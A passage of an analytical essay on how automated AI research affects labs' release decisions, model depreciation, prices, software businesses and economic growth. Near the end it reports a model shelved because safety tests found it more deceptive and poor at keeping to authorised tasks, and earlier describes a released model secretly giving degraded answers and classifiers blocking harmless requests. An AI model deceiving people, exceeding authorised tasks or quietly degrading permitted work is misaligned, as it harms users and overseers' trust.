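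Rivals will have agents too, though, and copying may be easier to automate than discovery. Agents work well with a clear target, and a published method or a released model gives them one. They could test many possible explanations for a competitor's improvement at once and keep the one that works. If copying sped up as much as research did, s would rise in proportion to d and the gap would stay the same, but the lag would shrink. If both became four times as fast, a three-month lag would fall to about three weeks.

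The figures from Raschka and Epoch AI show no sign of such a shrinking lag. So far, the evidence better fits a roughly constant lag, which would mean a wider gap in capability if progress sped up. But this is a weak test, because the clearest speed-up has been at a single company and is only about a year old. Nobody has yet observed how well rivals keep up with a lab that automates most of its research.

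A company that stays a few months behind can still have a good business, especially if its costs are low. Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, points out that once open-weight models can do a task, they make it much cheaper. But its author still pays for the most capable model, and thinks the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. On this view, open-weight developers could match every advance within months and still miss the period when customers pay the most for it.

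## Would labs sell their best models or keep them for their own research?

In 2026 labs mostly did both. Their own staff used the full model first, and customers got it later or with some uses blocked. Keeping its best model private protects a lab's lead, because rivals can't rent or distil a model they can't access. It also frees chips for research. But the lab gives up revenue, users, and usage data that would show where the model fails.

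### The price of an extra week

Suppose a lab earns $40 billion a year and splits its compute evenly between customers and research. It then changes the split to 40 percent for customers and 60 percent for research, so customers have a fifth less compute and research has a fifth more. If revenue falls in proportion to customers' compute, the lab loses $8 billion a year. If research speed rises with the square root of research compute, it increases by a factor of √1.2, or about 1.095, which adds about five weeks of progress a year.

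Each extra week therefore costs $1.6 billion, or about two weeks of the lab's revenue. Serving even fewer customers would raise the cost per week. If the lab stopped serving them altogether, it would lose all $40 billion and gain about 22 weeks, at nearly $1.9 billion each.

The square root is an assumption. Research speed may respond more strongly to compute once agents do most of the work, because chips then run the researchers as well as the experiments. If agents did all the work and lost nothing by working in parallel, 20% more compute could make research 20% faster.

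| Elasticity of research speed to research compute | Extra progress a year | Revenue lost per extra week |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.4 weeks | $3.3 billion |
| 0.5 (the square root) | 5 weeks | $1.6 billion |
| 0.75 | 7.6 weeks | $1.0 billion |
| 1 | 10.4 weeks | $0.8 billion |

The lab may also make more progress each week. If automation raised the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency from fourfold to eightfold, as in one Hyperdimensional scenario, five extra weeks would make the lab's models 1.22 times as efficient instead of 1.14 times.

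The $8 billion revenue loss is probably too high, because a lab would cut its least profitable customers first and could raise prices for the rest. The five weeks of extra progress a year is probably too high as well, because ideas get harder to find. If the return to research is 1, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, the extra progress would level off at about four weeks in total, while the revenue loss would recur every year. The extra progress would keep growing only if the feedback loop were strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

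### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour review to check that the model wouldn't damage internal systems. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the company then decided against a general release, largely because Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers by itself. On April 7 it offered the model through a programme called Project Glasswing to a limited number of organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. In the programme's first weeks, the model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now fixing flaws rather than finding them.

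Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview for security reasons, though it said its scaling policy did not require this. The decision also affected competition. When Anthropic polled its researchers in March about how much more they produced with the model, no customer could use it.

The next release was less restrictive. On June 9 Anthropic launched one model in two forms, Claude Mythos 5 for trusted partners and Claude Fable 5 for everyone else (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). Fable 5 has the same weights plus classifiers, programs that watch for requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts at distillation, and frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train a large language model. In Anthropic's apps, a request that triggers a classifier goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice.

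Fable 5 originally gave no such notice for requests about AI development. It answered them, but Anthropic had deliberately made the answers less useful. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert calling this "appalling". Anthropic made the restriction visible within two days. Fortune (2026) reported the company's estimate that the restriction would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

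Anthropic says it wants to avoid speeding up developers whose models would pose similar risks but lack similar safeguards. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that critics suspect Anthropic simply doesn't want to help competitors. The restriction would look much the same with either motive, and Anthropic may have both.

This kind of release helps a lab protect its lead while giving up little revenue. If the estimate of 0.03 percent is right, Anthropic could sell to almost everyone while refusing the requests that would help rivals most directly. However, this frees hardly any chips for research, because customers still use the model for everything else. Rivals can also still use it for ordinary programming, which is a large part of AI research.

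### How long the public waits

Companies rarely state when their staff began using a model, so there are only a few intervals to compare.

| Model | What the interval covers | Length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI's safety work before the public release | 6 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | First general use by staff to release to partners | 6 weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview, then Claude Fable 5 | First general use by staff to public release of a slightly stronger model, with some uses blocked | 15 weeks |
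| GPT-5.6 Sol | Release to approved customers to reported government clearance for a broad launch | 12 days |

The fifteen-week delay probably left at least as large a gap in ability as the six-month delay. At the pace of progress before 2024, six months added about 4 points on the ECI. Fifteen weeks adds about 4.5 points at the industry's pace since then, and about 8.5 points at the pace METR found at Anthropic. If progress keeps speeding up, labs could release models sooner than they used to and still leave the public further behind.

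OpenAI has also used models that weren't available to the public. In October 2026, it posted hundreds of mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, Retraction Watch reported. This let OpenAI show what the model could do without selling access to it, but the manuscripts don't show how long OpenAI kept the model private or whether the company used it for AI research.

### When the government sets the delay

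The US government now has a role in these decisions. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), that told agencies to design a voluntary early-access programme. The programme covers models whose hacking abilities exceed a threshold based on classified tests. Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The public could wait considerably longer, because the 30 days come before the partners' access. The order also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

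Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both models offline to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them, according to O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. On June 26 the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. The same day, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to administration-approved customers. OpenAI had planned an open launch and objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default".

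Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the programme is voluntary in name only, since OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank is a firm critic of the administration, but Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, also concluded in July that the government, not the labs, was choosing who could use new models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration finalised the programme's rules in August without publishing them. The rules were still secret on October 13, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*.

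These delays cost a lab sales, but the order doesn't restrict how the lab's staff use the model in the meantime. A 30-day review could therefore give the lab an extra month of private use that it didn't ask for. If every leading lab waits equally long, the delay mainly widens the gap between the labs and everyone else. If the government clears one lab's model faster than another's, the difference could also change which lab earns the most from its research.

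### What researchers expected

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and asked what labs would do with models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected labs to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on the government. The abstract gives a higher count, 17 of 25, for a looser prediction that companies or governments would increasingly reserve advanced coding and research systems for themselves.

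The most common reason for expecting secrecy, which came up in 12 interviews, was that a released model would help competitors. Ten people mentioned limited compute. One of them, a former frontier lab employee, thought $100,000 of compute might do work that would cost $1 million in AI researchers' salaries. If so, few customers could outbid the lab's own research department. Six people mentioned security or the risk that others would copy the model's abilities.

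On the other side, ten interviewees thought financial pressure would force labs to release their best models. Seven thought the government might stop labs from keeping them to themselves. So far, the US government has instead delayed releases that labs wanted to make. Interviewees cited security less often than competition or compute as a reason to withhold models, but it was the reason Anthropic gave in the best-known case.

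The study is more useful as a list of arguments than as a forecast. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, but only 25 agreed to take part, and only seven of the participants worked at a frontier lab at the time. The sample was not random, and a single researcher sorted the reasons into categories.

### Can a lab afford to wait?

A startup founder in the study argued that labs are less likely to keep their best models to themselves than people think, because they "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and investors want to see revenue grow. A lab that withholds its best model also risks losing customers to a competitor that sells its own. A researcher at a frontier lab pointed out that labs know far less about other industries than about AI, so they have more to gain by selling to experts in those industries than by trying to automate the work on their own.

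The evidence for investor pressure is mostly opinion, but Anthropic's behaviour in June is consistent with it. The company says it made Fable 5's classifiers broad at first "in order to launch Fable more quickly", and planned to make them more precise afterwards. It therefore accepted blocking some harmless requests in order to start selling sooner.

Labs also have options between selling their best model and keeping it private. They can release it a few months late, block certain uses, or sell a weaker version. One PhD student in the study expected labs to keep their largest models private and distil them into cheaper ones for customers. This would bring in revenue for investors and give customers a competitive product without letting rivals copy the original.

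A model that needs less compute to serve customers also changes the compute trade-off. If each customer took a fifth less compute to serve and paid the same price, the lab in the example could move its ten points to research without losing any of the $8 billion.

How much a lab can hold back depends on its competitors. If it is three months ahead, it can sell a three-month-old model and still match the best product on the market. If a rival is level and sells its best model, the lab has to do the same or lose customers. The leading American labs have recently been close enough that none could hold back much for long unless the others did too. Several labs might keep their best models private for a while without any agreement, but each could win customers by releasing first. They would have less reason to release if automation made private use more valuable than the extra sales.

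Toner and colleagues warn that if the gap grows, people outside the industry will find it harder to help manage the risks, since they can't test or study models they don't have. Fist and colleagues say a company with much better models than everyone else could gain a great deal of economic power, or an advantage in hacking and persuasion, though they call these risks speculative.

Under one of their proposals, if automated research passed a risk threshold, the government would give companies incentives to move compute and staff from the riskiest work to serving customers, building new applications or making research automation safer. In the example, moving ten points from research to customers would slow research by about five and a half weeks a year at the square-root rate. It could also raise revenue by $8 billion if the lab found enough customers at the same price.

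## How fast would models, prices and products be replaced?

Anthropic and OpenAI now release a new flagship model about every two months, roughly twice as often as before late 2025. On one large marketplace for AI models, a new frontier model loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks. Faster research could shorten that period further, leaving labs less time to recover what each model cost to develop. The businesses that use the models change more slowly, and nobody can say how much of the disruption they have seen comes from automated research rather than from AI in general.

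### What a model is worth when a better one is coming

The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt published a model of "creative destruction" in 1992, in which each new product wipes out the profits of the one before. It leads to a simple formula:

value of an innovation = yearly profit / (interest rate + replacement rate)

The replacement rate is the average number of times a year that someone brings out a better product. Lecture notes from Helsinki GSE, a graduate school of economics, derive the formula by looking at a very short period in which the owner of an innovation collects a little profit and runs a small risk of losing everything to a newcomer. The owner's return is the profit minus the expected loss from replacement, and it must equal the interest the same money would earn.

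Suppose a model earns $10 billion a year, before the cost of developing it, and the interest rate is 10 percent. If a better model is released once a year on average, the model is worth 10/(0.1 + 1), or about $9.1 billion. If that happens four times a year, it is worth about $2.4 billion. A lab that spent $3 billion on development would gain about $6.1 billion in the first case and lose about $0.6 billion in the second.

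But four models worth about $2.4 billion each are worth $9.8 billion together, slightly more than the single model. Faster replacement leaves the industry's total profit before development costs about the same and divides it among more models. Whether labs can still recover those costs depends on whether automation also makes each model cheaper to develop. Four models a year would lose money at $3 billion each, or $12 billion in total, but would leave almost $7 billion if each cost $750 million. Since experiments take up most of a frontier lab's research compute, costs would probably fall that far only if agents could find good methods with far fewer experiments.

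A lab may keep developing new models even when each one barely pays for itself. If a rival is about to take the market anyway, the lab will lose the old model's profit even if it stops, so a small profit from a new model is better than none. Some of the spending also produces data, methods and infrastructure that the lab can use for later models. If half of the $3 billion is reusable in this way, the lab has to earn back only $1.5 billion from this model, which is profitable even if models are replaced four times a year.

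### How quickly models lose customers

The best measurements come from *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026), which reconstructs weekly sales of 358 model versions on OpenRouter between February 2024 and October 2026. OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers can switch between models by changing one line of code. The paper counts a version as frontier if it was in the top tenth for capability when it came out.

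The median frontier version lost half of its revenue share in the twelve weeks after its first month on sale, and the central estimate is a loss of 96 percent over a year. A 96 percent loss corresponds to a replacement rate of about 3.2 a year in the formula, which would make the model in the example worth $3.0 billion. Newer models from other companies took about four-fifths of the lost share. The developer's own newer models took between a tenth and a third, which matters because a lab that replaces its own model keeps the customers.

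These figures are shares of a fast-growing market. OpenRouter's revenue rose about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, so the version's revenue in dollars fell by only 8 percent. OpenAI's and Anthropic's total revenue grew more slowly, and if the whole market grew at their pace, the version's revenue would fall by 67 to 78 percent. Assuming that slower growth and a 60 percent profit margin, Zhang and colleagues calculate that within a month of launch, a model needs revenue at a yearly rate of about three times its development cost, or about $3 billion a year for a model that cost $1 billion.

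OpenRouter's customers probably switch more readily than most. The data don't include large companies with negotiated contracts or the labs' own apps. The decline also varied by use. A frontier version lost half of its share in nine weeks in programming and in 29 weeks in role-play, while its share in translation did not fall during the first year.

Faster research should speed up the decline. In Zhang and colleagues' statistical model, a version's share falls at a rate equal to customers' sensitivity to capability multiplied by the growth in rivals' capability. If that growth doubled and customers' sensitivity stayed the same, a version would lose half its share in about six weeks instead of twelve, and the model valued at $3.0 billion would be worth $1.5 billion. But customers' sensitivity fell by about a fifth after May 2025, possibly because the leading models had become more alike. Further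 falls would offset some of the effect of faster research.

The race could still be good for customers. Zhang and colleagues found that the profit a better model takes from rivals was about three-quarters as large as the benefit customers get without paying for it. This suggests that labs invest too little in better models. The comparison leaves out accidents, misuse and other harm to people outside the market, so it doesn't support racing on safety grounds.

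### How often labs release and retire models

The timing of model releases changed clearly around November 2025, according to release dates from endoflife.date, a website that tracks how long software products remain available. The averages below cover only each company's top models, including OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 but not mid-sized models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Company | First and last model | Average time between flagships |
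|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 3 (March 2024) to Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 105 days |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) to Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 58 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o (May 2024) to GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 137 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 (November 2025) to GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 62 days |

The result depends on which models are counted. Claude Opus 4.8 was Anthropic's top model for only 12 days before Fable 5 came out, and excluding Opus 4.8 raises the company's recent average to 70 days.

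Labs can also release more often by making each improvement smaller. Anthropic has been releasing flagship models 1.8 times as often as before, and METR estimates that the company's models are improving 1.9 times as fast, so the average improvement is probably about the same size. OpenAI has been releasing flagships 2.2 times as often, while METR estimates that models from all developers are improving 1.4 times as fast. Unless OpenAI's progress sped up much more than the industry's, its releases now bring smaller improvements.

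Retirement dates have changed less. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and OpenAI's equivalent page list the date when each model stops accepting requests, and some of these dates are still in the future.

| Model | Release | Shutdown | Time on sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | January 2026 | 22 months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | January 2027 | 32 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 months |
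| o3 | April 2025 | December 2026 | 20 months |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | April 2027 | 17 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | January 2027 | 14 months |

Models from 2025 have had shorter lifetimes than those from 2024, but lifetimes have not kept falling as releases sped up. Google's *Gemini deprecations*, as of December 2025, listed lifetimes of at least about a year for its main models. Because releases are more frequent but lifetimes are similar, more models are on sale at once. Anthropic listed 16 active models in December 2026. It says it retires old models to free capacity for new ones, so a shortage of chips could shorten lifetimes even if research did not speed up.

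Customers have usually left long before a model shuts down. According to Zhang and colleagues, developers typically announce a retirement 11 months after release, when the model has only 2.5 percent of its peak revenue share. A lab that spread a model's cost over the time until shutdown would greatly overestimate how long the model brings in revenue.

### How fast prices fall

Buyers can now get last year's level of ability much more cheaply. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found that the median price of a million input tokens fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under 50 cents in early 2026. The price therefore fell about fourfold a year, but the median covers models of very different quality.

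Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated in *The Price of Progress* that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of five to ten a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Zhang and colleagues found that the price per token, adjusted for capability, speed and other features, fell 71 percent a year. OpenAI has given a much larger figure, a 40-fold yearly fall in the "price per intelligence unit", as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI says your routine work is too mundane for you to notice*.

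| Measure | Yearly fall in price | Cost after two years of a task that cost $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Token price at a fixed capability (Zhang and colleagues) | 3.4x | $84 |
| Cost of reaching a fixed test score (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5x to 10x | $10 to $40 |
| OpenAI's price per unit of intelligence (The Decoder) | 40x | 63 cents |

The two academic estimates are more believable as averages, because they cover many models and explain their methods. A 40-fold fall is possible for some kinds of work. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of achieving the highest scores on the science test fell 31-fold a year, while the price of achieving the lowest fell only 1.7-fold.

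But costs have risen for buyers who always want the best model. The cost of running frontier models on these tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models became larger and reasoned for longer. Faster research could therefore make routine work very cheap without reducing what companies spend on the hardest problems.

Existing models rarely get cheaper. Zhang and colleagues found that list prices changed in only 3.5 percent of weekly observations, and that prices fell mainly because customers moved to newer models that offered more for the money. Customers who can't switch therefore get little of the benefit.

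### Businesses built on models

A new model can help or destroy a software company, depending on what the company sells. Suppose a startup charges $50 a month for a tool that summarises contracts, and pays a lab $5 a month for the model behind it. If the lab cut its price by 71 percent, the startup would save $3.55 a month per customer. But if the lab's own app summarised contracts just as well at no extra charge, the startup could lose the whole $50.

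Investors worried about the second possibility in early 2026. Software companies lost about $1 trillion in market value between mid-January and mid-February, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026), an investment publication. By early March, a large fund of software shares was about 30 percent below its September 2025 peak, while a fund of chip companies had gained 30 percent over the same period. Advisor Perspectives attributed the sell-off to AI product launches, especially Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Frontier, an agent for businesses. Struta (2026), writing for S&P Global, also pointed to the two labs' new coding tools.

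Software stocks have since recovered much of the loss. Jose (2026), in *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade*, reported in October that expected earnings had risen sharply and that several analysts thought fears of AI disruption had been largely overstated. Ehsan (2026), in *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April*, wrote that one software fund had gained 41 percent since April. A fund that has fallen 30 percent must rise 43 percent to recover its loss. Henriques (2026), in *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't*, called the sell-off a misguided panic.

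The average hides large differences between companies. When the software index first recovered its 2026 losses, the trade blog SaaStr (2026) noted that infrastructure companies accounted for most of the gain. Shares of Snowflake, which sells data storage and analysis, had risen 49 percent in a week on AI-driven results, but the median software company was still in "a deep hole". More AI use means more data to store and process, so it could help a company like Snowflake while hurting one that sells an easily copied feature.

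Investors seem to have made this kind of distinction during the sell-off too. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) compared how several AI announcements affected the share prices of vendors that service old computer systems, financial companies that depend on those systems, and other software and infrastructure companies. Around the main event, on February 24, share prices fell most sharply for companies that would lose the most revenue if AI made old systems easier to modernise. The study covered only 31 companies, so its evidence is suggestive at best.

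Agents also make it easier for customers to build software themselves, which is the subject of *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026). How much they save depends heavily on maintenance costs. Suppose a company pays $300,000 a year for a program that agents could rebuild for $200,000. If its own version costs $250,000 a year to maintain and keep secure, the company saves $50,000 a year and needs four years to recover the $200,000. If agents also halve the maintenance cost, it needs about 14 months.

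Labs are in a strong position when they sell their own applications. In *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026), OpenAI's finance chief argues that one investment in research improves many products at once, and that the company can offer new abilities directly to more than a billion weekly users. But labs also drop products. OpenAI shut down its video model Sora 2 in September 2026, less than a year after release, and scheduled Agent Builder, a tool customers used to build their own agents, to shut down on November 30.

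Some evidence suggests that applications outlast the models inside them. Zhang and colleagues examined 277 applications on OpenRouter and found that frontier models lost share because individual applications switched to newer ones. Applications that relied on older models grew slightly faster than the rest. However, the sample may have missed applications that failed quickly, so the study doesn't show that application companies are safe.

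### What does not speed up

Customers have to check that a new model works for them before they switch. Anthropic advises testing it thoroughly well before the old model's retirement date, and OpenAI recommends sending typical requests to both models and comparing the answers, speed and cost. Customers may also need to change their code. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic removed three settings that programmers had used to control how varied a model's answers were.

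Suppose retesting costs $50,000 and a new model is 30 percent cheaper. A customer that spends $2 million a month on models recovers the cost in two or three days. One that spends $20,000 a month needs more than eight months. In that time, a lab that releases a flagship every two months would release four more. The small customer would do better to skip most releases and switch only when a much better model arrives or the old one is about to shut down.

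Customers can put off switching models only until the old one is shut down. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice for its main models, while Anthropic promises at least 60 days. With only 60 days' notice, a bank that needs three months to approve a replacement would have to start before the retirement was announced. However, Anthropic publishes the earliest possible retirement date about a year ahead.

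Procurement and trust could become larger obstacles as research speeds up. If a hospital takes six months to approve a model, and its supplier releases a new flagship every two months, the hospital's model will be three generations old on its first day of use. The hospital could shorten the delay by approving a supplier and a testing procedure instead of each model, but it would then have to trust models it had not yet seen. Even individuals take time to find uses for AI. Friar reports that people on personal ChatGPT plans sent about 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up than in their first month, although better models may explain some of the increase.

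Safety testing can also delay a release, even if a lab develops the model quickly. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised.

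OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, about eleven weeks after its previous flagship. An October release would have made the gap four to eight weeks. The delay was fairly short, perhaps because OpenAI could develop a successor quickly. In the meantime, the company released two other GPT-6.1 models, Sol and Terra.

A delay costs a lab a larger share of a model's value when rivals replace the model sooner. In the $10 billion example, holding a model back for a month costs about 9 percent of its value if rivals replace it once a year, but 29 percent if they replace it four times a year. The loss is $0.7 billion to $0.8 billion in both cases, but it is much harder to bear in the second, where the model is worth only $2.4 billion. Faster research could therefore increase the pressure on labs to shorten their tests, unless their rivals have to wait just as long.

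### How much of this comes from automated research?

Even before agents did much research, competition between human researchers made models lose customers quickly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80 percent of paid revenue on OpenRouter in early 2025 and lost three-quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release. GPT-4o's share fell from 18 percent to under 1 percent within a year of its launch.

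Anthropic's more frequent releases are easier to connect to automation. If AI alone makes progress there about 1.7 times as fast, as METR's rough guess implies, then without AI, improvements of the same size would have taken about 99 days each instead of 58, close to the earlier average of 105. This is only a rough indication, because Anthropic also chooses release dates for commercial and safety reasons.

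The one direct example for prices comes from Friar, who says that GPT-5.6 Sol helped improve the software OpenAI uses to run its models, which cut the cost of serving customers by 20 percent. Even if OpenAI passed on the whole saving, prices would fall only as much as they usually do in about two months. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a threefold yearly fall in prices to better algorithms, but their data end in November 2025, just as Anthropic's progress was speeding up. OpenAI expects AI research done by AI to determine the pace of progress "within the next few years", which suggests that most of the effect on prices is still to come.

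Nobody can make the same separation for software companies. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) combines data on agents' abilities, new software and share prices, but acknowledges that it can't identify the effect of agents, let alone of automated research. Investors who sold software shares in February were reacting to what Claude Cowork and Frontier could do, and would presumably have sold them even if people had done all the research behind those products. To measure how much automated research contributed to the damage, someone would need to know how much later the products would have appeared without it.

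## How much would the rest of the economy grow, and what would happen to jobs?

AI has had little measurable effect on economic growth so far. Estimates of its future effect range from less than a tenth of a percentage point of extra productivity growth a year to, in one model, infinite output within six years. The speed of AI research explains little of this range. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how quickly AI would improve. Even if AI improves very quickly, it may be good at only some kinds of work, and the work it can't do well may limit growth in the whole economy.

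### Narrow and broad capabilities

An AI system can get much better at AI research without getting much better at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by separating the narrow capability a system needs to improve algorithms from the broad capability that raises economic output. Only narrow capability feeds back into research, so research can keep speeding up while broad capability falls behind.

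How far broad capability lags behind algorithmic efficiency depends on how much capability rises with each one percent gain in efficiency. Suppose efficiency used to triple every year and now rises ninefold, which doubles its growth rate on a logarithmic scale. If each one percent gain now adds only half as much to broad capability, broad capability grows no faster than before, and the rest of the economy gets nothing extra from the lab's much faster research.

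Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, so today's methods might be enough to train AI to surpass human researchers at improving algorithms. They might not be enough to train AI to surpass nurses or site managers, whose work produces much less usable training data.

Cunningham and colleagues admit that such a clean split is unrealistic. Narrow progress would probably extend to most work that a computer can check quickly, including games, mathematics and much of software. The hundreds of mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI posted in October 2026 fit this pattern. Cunningham and colleagues also imagine discoveries in computational chemistry that lead to new materials, while progress in messier fields is slow.

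Narrow progress could suddenly turn into broad progress. An AI system working only to raise benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that lets models learn from a few examples while in use. Such a model could learn a hospital's routines on the job, so the shortage of training data would matter much less.

### What if software were free?

Even a broadly capable AI would raise output less than expected if some tasks stayed slow. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Jones (2026) compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. If AI made a phone company's design work free, the company would still need factories and shops.

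Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what would happen if AI did some tasks with infinite productivity and nothing else changed. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which here measures how easily tasks can substitute for one another, rather than labour and compute. If σ is below 1, the economy needs every task.

Software is about 2 percent of US output. When σ is one half, the relationship is

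1/output = 0.02/software + 0.98/everything else

with each quantity measured relative to its present level, so that all three start at 1. If software becomes infinite, its term drops to zero. Output is then 1/0.98, or 1.02, so an endless supply of free software makes the economy only 2 percent bigger. For any share s and any σ below 1, output is multiplied by

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

| Share of output that becomes infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
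|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent (software) | 1.01x | 1.02x | 1.06x |
| One third (half of all labour) | 1.19x | 1.5x | 3.4x |
| One half | 1.35x | 2x | 8x |
| 95 percent | 3.6x | 20x | 8,000x |

Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3 and treat the one-third case as the automation of all cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer. Jones published a later version of the calculation in a summer 2026 article. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), cognitive labour makes up half of the economy's inputs in that version, and replacing all of it raises GDP by 19 percent. The formula gives the same result if σ is 0.2.

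The history of computing suggests that σ is well below 1. A phone has about 100 million times as many transistors as a computer from the early 1970s, but people are not 100 million times as productive. The share of US output that goes to computing has stayed at roughly 3 to 4.5 percent since the mid-1980s, when it should have grown if cheap computing could easily replace other things. Farming shows the same thing over a longer period. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* points out that agriculture fell from 90 percent of GDP to 0.8 percent because machines made food cheap and people spent the savings on other things.

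The calculation leaves out a large source of growth because it holds the output of all other tasks fixed, as if the people who used to do the automated work stayed idle. In the one-third case, they would be half of all workers. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the same equations would give a gain of about 48 percent instead of 19. Much of the benefit from automating cognitive work depends on whether workers such as accountants and programmers can find useful work elsewhere.

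### How quickly could growth rise?

Earlier technologies took decades to change the economy. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of mechanical power in the US until 1920. The microprocessor came out in 1971, but the productivity gains from computers only appeared in the mid-1990s. Average US income has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870, a period that included electrification, antibiotics and the internet. Jones thinks these inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI could be the next such invention.

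Several economists have estimated AI's effect on growth over the next decade or so. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2024 paper by Daron Acemoglu, who expected AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices and estimated 0.7 points. In early 2025, Inference Magazine expected AI to add 3 to 9 points to economic growth, probably towards the lower end. The table adds each estimate to 2 percent growth.

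| Estimate | Extra growth a year | Output after ten years, if it is 100 today |
|---|---|---|
| No effect from AI | 0 | 122 |
| Acemoglu | Under 0.1 points | Under 124 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.7 points | 131 |
| Inference Magazine | 3 to 9 points | 163 to 284 |

All of these estimates came before agents could do most of the coding at a frontier lab, so the lower ones may understate how much work AI can now do. But none of them is a measurement, and better AI doesn't remove the other obstacles to growth.

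Jones and Tonetti simulate growth over several decades, with machines gradually taking over both ordinary production and the search for new ideas. In their model, more automation leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation. In one version, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have on average across US business since 1950. Growth then rises very gradually, and income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would be with constant growth.

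In the other version, all machines improve as quickly as computers have, which is 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. This version starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the usual US rate, so it is better read as an upper extreme than a forecast. Jones's updated simulations from May 2026 give slightly faster growth in both versions.

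The most useful number in the paper may be the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. It starts at 1.7 percent in the history-based version and 4 percent in the computer-based one. Automating half of the remaining tasks takes about 41 years at 1.7 percent and 17 years at 4 percent. Jones and Tonetti's approximate formula puts the threshold for explosive growth at about 1.75 percent, so the historical pace is already close to it, and the weak links mainly determine how long the explosion takes.

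To get these numbers, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken over each one in past years, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, the lower bound on machines' advantage over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The paper is also a preliminary draft. I trust its argument about weak links much more than its dates.

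Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes a different objection, that growth in Jones's simulations is slow almost entirely because the remaining human tasks hold back output, which stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. Bayesian Investor therefore pays more attention to the pace of automation and the arrival of general-purpose robots than to σ. He also notes that Jones's data series end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI. The objection is right about the long run, since growth in the simulations explodes once machines can do everything. But it depends on robots that can do physical work cheaply, and better research agents don't provide those by themselves.

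### The case for explosive growth

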